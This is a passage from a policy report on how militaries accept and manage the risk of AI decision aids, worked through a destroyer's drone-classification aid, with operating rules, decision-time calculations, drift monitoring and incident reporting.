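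On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to buy autonomous systems faster and set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its two leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance "will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such results are good evidence of whether a weapon is useful and may expose faults that a laboratory would miss, but they come from too few runs to reveal much about rare mishaps. Combat results also arrive after people have faced the danger, so they cannot support the first decision to accept the risk.

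### Congress and fiscal year 2027

As of October 2026, Congress had not settled its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The proposals would mostly affect risk acceptance indirectly. The House subcommittee's scheme for reporting AI incidents would give officials failure records to consult before they sign off on a risk. GAO has also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on who is responsible for AI work and on its AI workforce.

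Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests. The House had no matching provision, according to National Law Review, so Section 917 might not survive negotiations between the chambers. The president can create such a command without new legislation, though he has to notify Congress and the Senate has to confirm the four-star commander. The purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may need a new law.

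A single command could put testers alongside the people who need the weapons, which should alert developers to faults sooner. But its testing power needs the closest scrutiny because the command would also have a stake in the weapons passing, and after the cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office, there would be fewer outsiders to object.

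## Operating procedures, training and monitoring

An acquisition official accepts the risk of the destroyer's decision aid once, but the captain must manage that risk on every patrol. The captain can decide where the crew uses the aid, who checks it and when to turn it off, but can't retrain the classifier. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) observes that much of the attention to governing military AI has gone to treaties and international law, and argues that oversight must also cover a system's whole life cycle.

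### The five steps on one patrol

If the destroyer in the earlier convoy example escorts ships through the strait for five weeks, it can expect to meet about one armed swarm and 100 harmless groups of drones. The Department of the Air Force revised its five-step process in 2026, partly to match those of the other services, so the process suits a ship reasonably well.

The captain's staff first identify the hazards. An armed swarm might get through because the aid labelled it harmless, or the ship might fire on fishing drones that the aid labelled hostile. The Air Force instruction also treats fatigue and poor training as hazards, so the staff should list officer fatigue as well as classifier errors.

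Next, the staff assess each hazard's severity, its probability and the crew's exposure to it. Suppose half the encounters happen in fog, and the aid misses 0.5% of armed swarms in clear weather and 8% in fog. If the officer accepts nine out of ten wrong labels, the chance of an unopposed attack during the patrol is about 3.8%. The instruction's sample matrix describes probability in words, without numerical boundaries, so one staff officer might call 3.8% "seldom" and rate a potentially fatal hazard High, while another might call it "rarely" and rate it Medium. A higher risk rating requires a more senior decision-maker.

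The third step is to choose controls. Turning the aid off in fog sounds cautious, but it could make the ship less safe. Let *m* be the aid's miss rate, *w* the share of its wrong labels that the officer accepts, and *c* the share of armed swarms that the crew misses without the aid. Counting only missed swarms, turning the aid off helps if:

*mw* > *c*

In fog, *mw* is 0.08 × 0.9, or 7.2%. A crew that misses 10% on its own would therefore do better with the aid. A better control is to keep the aid's alarms in fog but treat "harmless" as "unknown", so that the crew makes its own identification. The aid and the crew would then both have to miss the swarm, which would happen 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent. That would cut the chance of an unopposed attack over the whole patrol from 3.8% to about 0.6%. The real figure would be higher, because fog also hinders the crew.

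Controls have drawbacks, and the staff must check that one doesn't undermine another. An extra camera operator on each watch, for example, may leave the crew with less sleep. If the remaining risk outweighs the benefit, the captain reports this to the next level of command, which can provide help, change or cancel the mission, or accept the risk.

The captain applies the controls by writing them into the ship's orders, naming the people responsible and running a drill before the ship enters the strait. The last step, supervision, continues throughout the patrol. The staff repeat the assessment when the people, equipment or mission changes. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management (RM) Guidelines and Tools* (2022) advises commanders to document why they accepted a risk, which would help a new captain decide whether the reasons still hold.

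The result could be a single page of local rules:

| Question | Rule for this patrol |
|---|---|
| Where may the crew use the aid? | Anywhere in the strait, but the crew ignores its advice to fire within five kilometres of the fishing grounds. In fog, "harmless" means "unknown". |
| Who must confirm? | The camera operator identifies the swarm before seeing the aid's label. The officer on watch then decides. |
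| What independent evidence does the officer need? | One source that does not pass through the aid, such as the camera or another ship's report. The officer needs it before firing, and before dismissing any swarm within ten kilometres. |
| What if there is no time? | If drones are about to come too close to stop, the officer may act on the available evidence, within the rules of engagement. |
| When must the crew turn the aid off? | After a radar fault or an untested update, or if it misses more than one in nine armed swarms in recorded tests. Any watch officer may turn it off, but only the captain may turn it back on. |

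The limit of one in nine comes from setting *w* to 0.9 and *c* to 10% in the inequality above. The rule about dismissing a swarm applies when the aid recommends no launch.

### CSET's framework for decision aids

The CSET study *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) offers commanders a simplified framework for judging a decision aid, covering scope, data, and human-machine interaction.

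To check scope, a commander asks what the aid is for and whether the present situation resembles the one it was built for. Predictions of human behaviour need more scrutiny than predictions based on physics, because some uncertainty about what an enemy will do can't be removed. The warship's label "harmless" combines a physical claim that the drone carries no weapon, which a better sensor might check, with a prediction that its operator doesn't intend to attack. "No weapon detected" would be a more accurate label.

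The commander asks whether the training data support the aid's conclusions. Military data are often scarce or skewed, because enemies hide their rarest capabilities and one heavily used sensor can supply most of the records. The commander also asks about human-machine interaction, including how operators understand the output and what person and machine can do as a team. These questions extend to how the organisation responds to the aid, since it may use the aid everywhere because it seems easy to use, or cut staff because it seems fast.

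CSET recommends five measures, all of which concern people and organisations instead of technology.

| Recommendation | What it could mean on the destroyer |
|---|---|
| Set context- and risk-based criteria for deployment | The captain specifies the time, place and conditions of use, and adjusts the settings as they change |
| Train and qualify operators | Officers pass an examination before they use the aid in decisions to fire |
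| Establish a continuous certification cycle | The whole crew shows regularly that it can use the aid as the captain intends |
| Designate a Responsible AI officer | One officer passes on new information and reports incidents |
| Document incidents and harms | The ship sends its reports to a central repository that other crews and developers can search |

Probasco and colleagues cite the Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun for last-ditch defence against missiles, as an older example of such rules. It can fire by itself, but crews enable automatic firing only under strict conditions and according to a well-known protocol. The study does not measure how reliably crews follow the protocol. It also focuses on larger decisions, such as coordinating several units, and excludes tools that select tactical targets. The study's questions still apply to the warship's aid, but the crew has much less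 time to answer them during an engagement.

### Time limits and updates

Cruz and colleagues recommend required reaction times for people as well as software. They add that the warship's limit should change as the threat approaches, but give no figures. A navy could calculate the limit from the drones' distance *d*, their speed *v*, the closest distance *s* at which the ship can afford to stop them, and the time *L* between an order and the interceptor's arrival:

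time to decide = (*d* − *s*) / *v* − *L*

If the drones fly at 50 metres per second and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach them, an officer who must stop them three kilometres from the ship has 120 seconds to decide when they are ten kilometres away, but only 20 seconds when they are five kilometres away. Reading the display and checking the camera takes 14 seconds in the earlier example, so the officer must start before the drones come within 4.7 kilometres.

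A maximum decision time prevents late decisions but may encourage careless ones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion might well cover a destroyer defending itself. Five seconds would also be too short for the 14-second check, so an officer could comply with the rule and still approve the recommendation without completing it.

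Updates can create a different timing problem. Cruz and colleagues want monthly updates to data on enemy tactics and at least yearly updates to the concept of operations, the document that describes how a force intends to fight and use its systems. On that schedule, the aid's data could change a dozen times before anyone revised the document. Cruz and colleagues trace several disagreements in the missile defence scenario to officers and software following different processes. If an update changes how the aid labels small swarms, the ship's orders should change on the same day.

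### When two aids disagree

At the airfield, the strategic aid recommends attacking the bombers, while the local aid recommends attacking the cruise missiles. Cruz and colleagues list "insufficient protocol for non-concurrence" as a high risk, but their remedy is mostly software that can process several recommendations. The commanders also need a rule for what to do when that software fails.

For example, the local commander could have authority over anything due to hit the base within ten minutes, and the strategic headquarters over everything else. If they had not settled a dispute by a set deadline, the local decision would stand, and the base would report it to headquarters so that nobody assigned the same interceptors twice. This rule might sometimes lead them to fire at the worse of two targets, but it would prevent a delay in which nobody fired at either.

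The Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* offers a way to score linked systems. Assessors rate each system's remaining risks, estimate as a percentage how strongly one system influences the other, and add that percentage of the first system's score to the second's. If the strategic aid scores 10 and has a 30% influence on the local aid, the local aid's score rises by 3. The base can then see that it inherits risks from other people's systems. But the percentage is an estimate, and two aids with low scores can still give conflicting advice.

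The guide's scale is also too coarse for weapons. Its "very unlikely" category runs from about 0 to 20%, so a 19% chance of losing the ship could receive the same score, 4, as a one-in-a-million chance. One of the guide's sample thresholds accepts individual risks that score below 6 but also requires zero risk of human harm, which no weapon could meet.

### What training can do

Probasco and colleagues want operators to combine classroom study with practice, beginning in safe settings. Cruz and colleagues recommend training people before they first use the system, with a refresher every year. Neither study measures how much training reduces a crew's errors. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians, but the researchers could not show that training was the reason.

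The content of training probably matters more than its length. Cruz and colleagues argue that successful live-fire events build confidence in AI, and cite a 2020 Army trial in Arizona with a reported 98% success rate. More confidence helps a crew that ignores good advice, but it can harm a crew that already trusts the aid too much. Because trainees may never see a system with that success rate fail, instructors can plant wrong labels, such as "harmless" on an armed swarm, as testers do in crew trials.

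Crews also have to practise without the aid. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and engage manually. If the destroyer's crew lost practice and its own miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, it would have to tolerate a much worse aid, because turning the aid off would help only once the aid missed more than 22% of armed swarms.

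### Logs and drift

Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely log how they use an aid and how well it works, and share the results with data scientists and test specialists. For each swarm, the destroyer's crew could record the sensor data, the software version and settings, the aid's label, the officer's decision and the independent evidence. They should also record what the swarm turned out to be, but this entry will often be blank. A swarm that the aid labels harmless may fly away without anyone learning whether it carried weapons.

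Monitoring is supposed to reveal drift, a concept shift that develops over time. Cruz and colleagues give the example of software that correctly identifies airborne objects from an adversary's known test range but wrongly classifies them as a danger to a defended area. They call for continuous monitoring but don't describe a method.

A simple method is to count confirmed errors. Suppose the crew can confirm 200 labels a month, and tests showed that the aid gets 1% of such labels wrong. The captain has to decide how many errors should trigger a review.

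| Errors that trigger a review | Chance of a needless review if the error rate is still 1% | Chance of a review if the rate has risen to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 72% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 56% |

Even at the most sensitive setting, the crew would overlook a tripled error rate in about one month out of seven. These counts would also come almost entirely from harmless contacts. A ship that meets one armed swarm per patrol can't detect a change in its miss rate by counting misses. Combining the records of all 70 destroyers would give the navy about 70 armed encounters over the same period. Replaying recorded attacks every week would reveal a faulty update or a degraded sensor, but not a tactic the enemy invented after the recordings.

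Three of the ten offices in GAO's survey did not know whether they would continuously monitor their system's output.

### Who can withdraw the aid

Probasco and colleagues say that commanders should be able to reverse a deployment and should set the criteria for continuing it. On the destroyer, the watch officer could turn the aid off during an engagement, and the captain could withdraw it for the rest of the patrol. A fleet commander could withdraw a version from every ship if several crews reported the same fault. Stopping the aid should be easier than restarting it, since a crew under pressure might otherwise restart it before anyone had found the fault.

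Withdrawing the aid from the whole fleet can also be dangerous, because every ship loses it at once. The navy could instead return to the previous version, if it had kept a tested copy and that version did not have the fault.

### From an incident to the hazard record

Probasco and colleagues compare their proposed incident reports with the mishap reports that the armed services already file, often through a unit's safety officer. They also want the Pentagon to publish some of the incident reports. This could help other countries and civilian developers avoid the same error, and might help a foreign government recognise a malfunction that looks like an attack. An enemy could read the reports too, so a navy could publish the kind of error and its remedy but keep secret which approach pattern caused the decision aid's error.

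Near misses are harder to collect than mishaps. If the officer rejects a wrong label, nobody is hurt and the crew has little reason to write anything down. Yet the called-off boarding of the Chinese ship revealed a weakness in how staff checked AI-written intelligence before anyone died because of it. People may also stay silent to protect themselves or a colleague. The House subcommittee's proposed reporting programme includes protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, but other details remain vague.

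A report is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose the original risk assessment was based on officers checking labels independently, but in the logs they accept nine of every ten wrong labels. The programme's engineers should correct the probability in the hazard tracking system. In the earlier example, this correction raises the risk of an unopposed swarm from Serious to High, so a more senior official has to decide whether to accept it.

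Ships should send these engineers counts and descriptions rather than risk ratings, because the same rating can mean different things on operational and engineering scales. "High" is the second-highest of four levels in the Air Force's operational matrix, below "Extremely High", but it is the top level in MIL-STD-882E. An engineer who copied a commander's "High" into the hazard tracking system could overstate the risk.

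### How well procedures work

A ship's captain can change an operating rule in an hour, while developers may need months to change the software. Captains can also base rules on things the designers never knew, such as where a fishing fleet will be next week. But MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training among the weakest measures for reducing risk, because they work only if people follow them.

American destroyers provide some evidence that people often can't keep up with required training and procedures. In September 2017, after two destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors, GAO told Congress that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. GAO also cited a Navy study that found sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when the allowance was about 80. These failures concerned seamanship and workload, not AI, but the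 same crews would have to carry out the extra checks on a decision aid. Cruz and colleagues also acknowledge that units do not always follow rules on training and updates.

Expecting AI to save labor can make the staffing problem worse. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using AI did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. A rule that a second person must check every result is difficult to keep if commanders adopted the software so that they would not need that person.

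Inspections may overstate how well a rule works. Suppose a camera check catches 80% of wrong labels when the crew performs it. If they perform it 98% of the time on quiet days, it catches 78% of wrong labels on those days. If they perform it only half the time during a busy engagement, it catches 40%. An inspector who visits on a quiet day will record 78%, even though the ship's safety depends on the 40% caught during an engagement.

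The logs can show which rules people skip under pressure, and designers can build some of those rules into the system. For example, the display could hide the aid's label until the camera operator enters their own identification, with an override for emergencies. The crew would no longer have to remember the rule, though a tired operator could still enter a guess.
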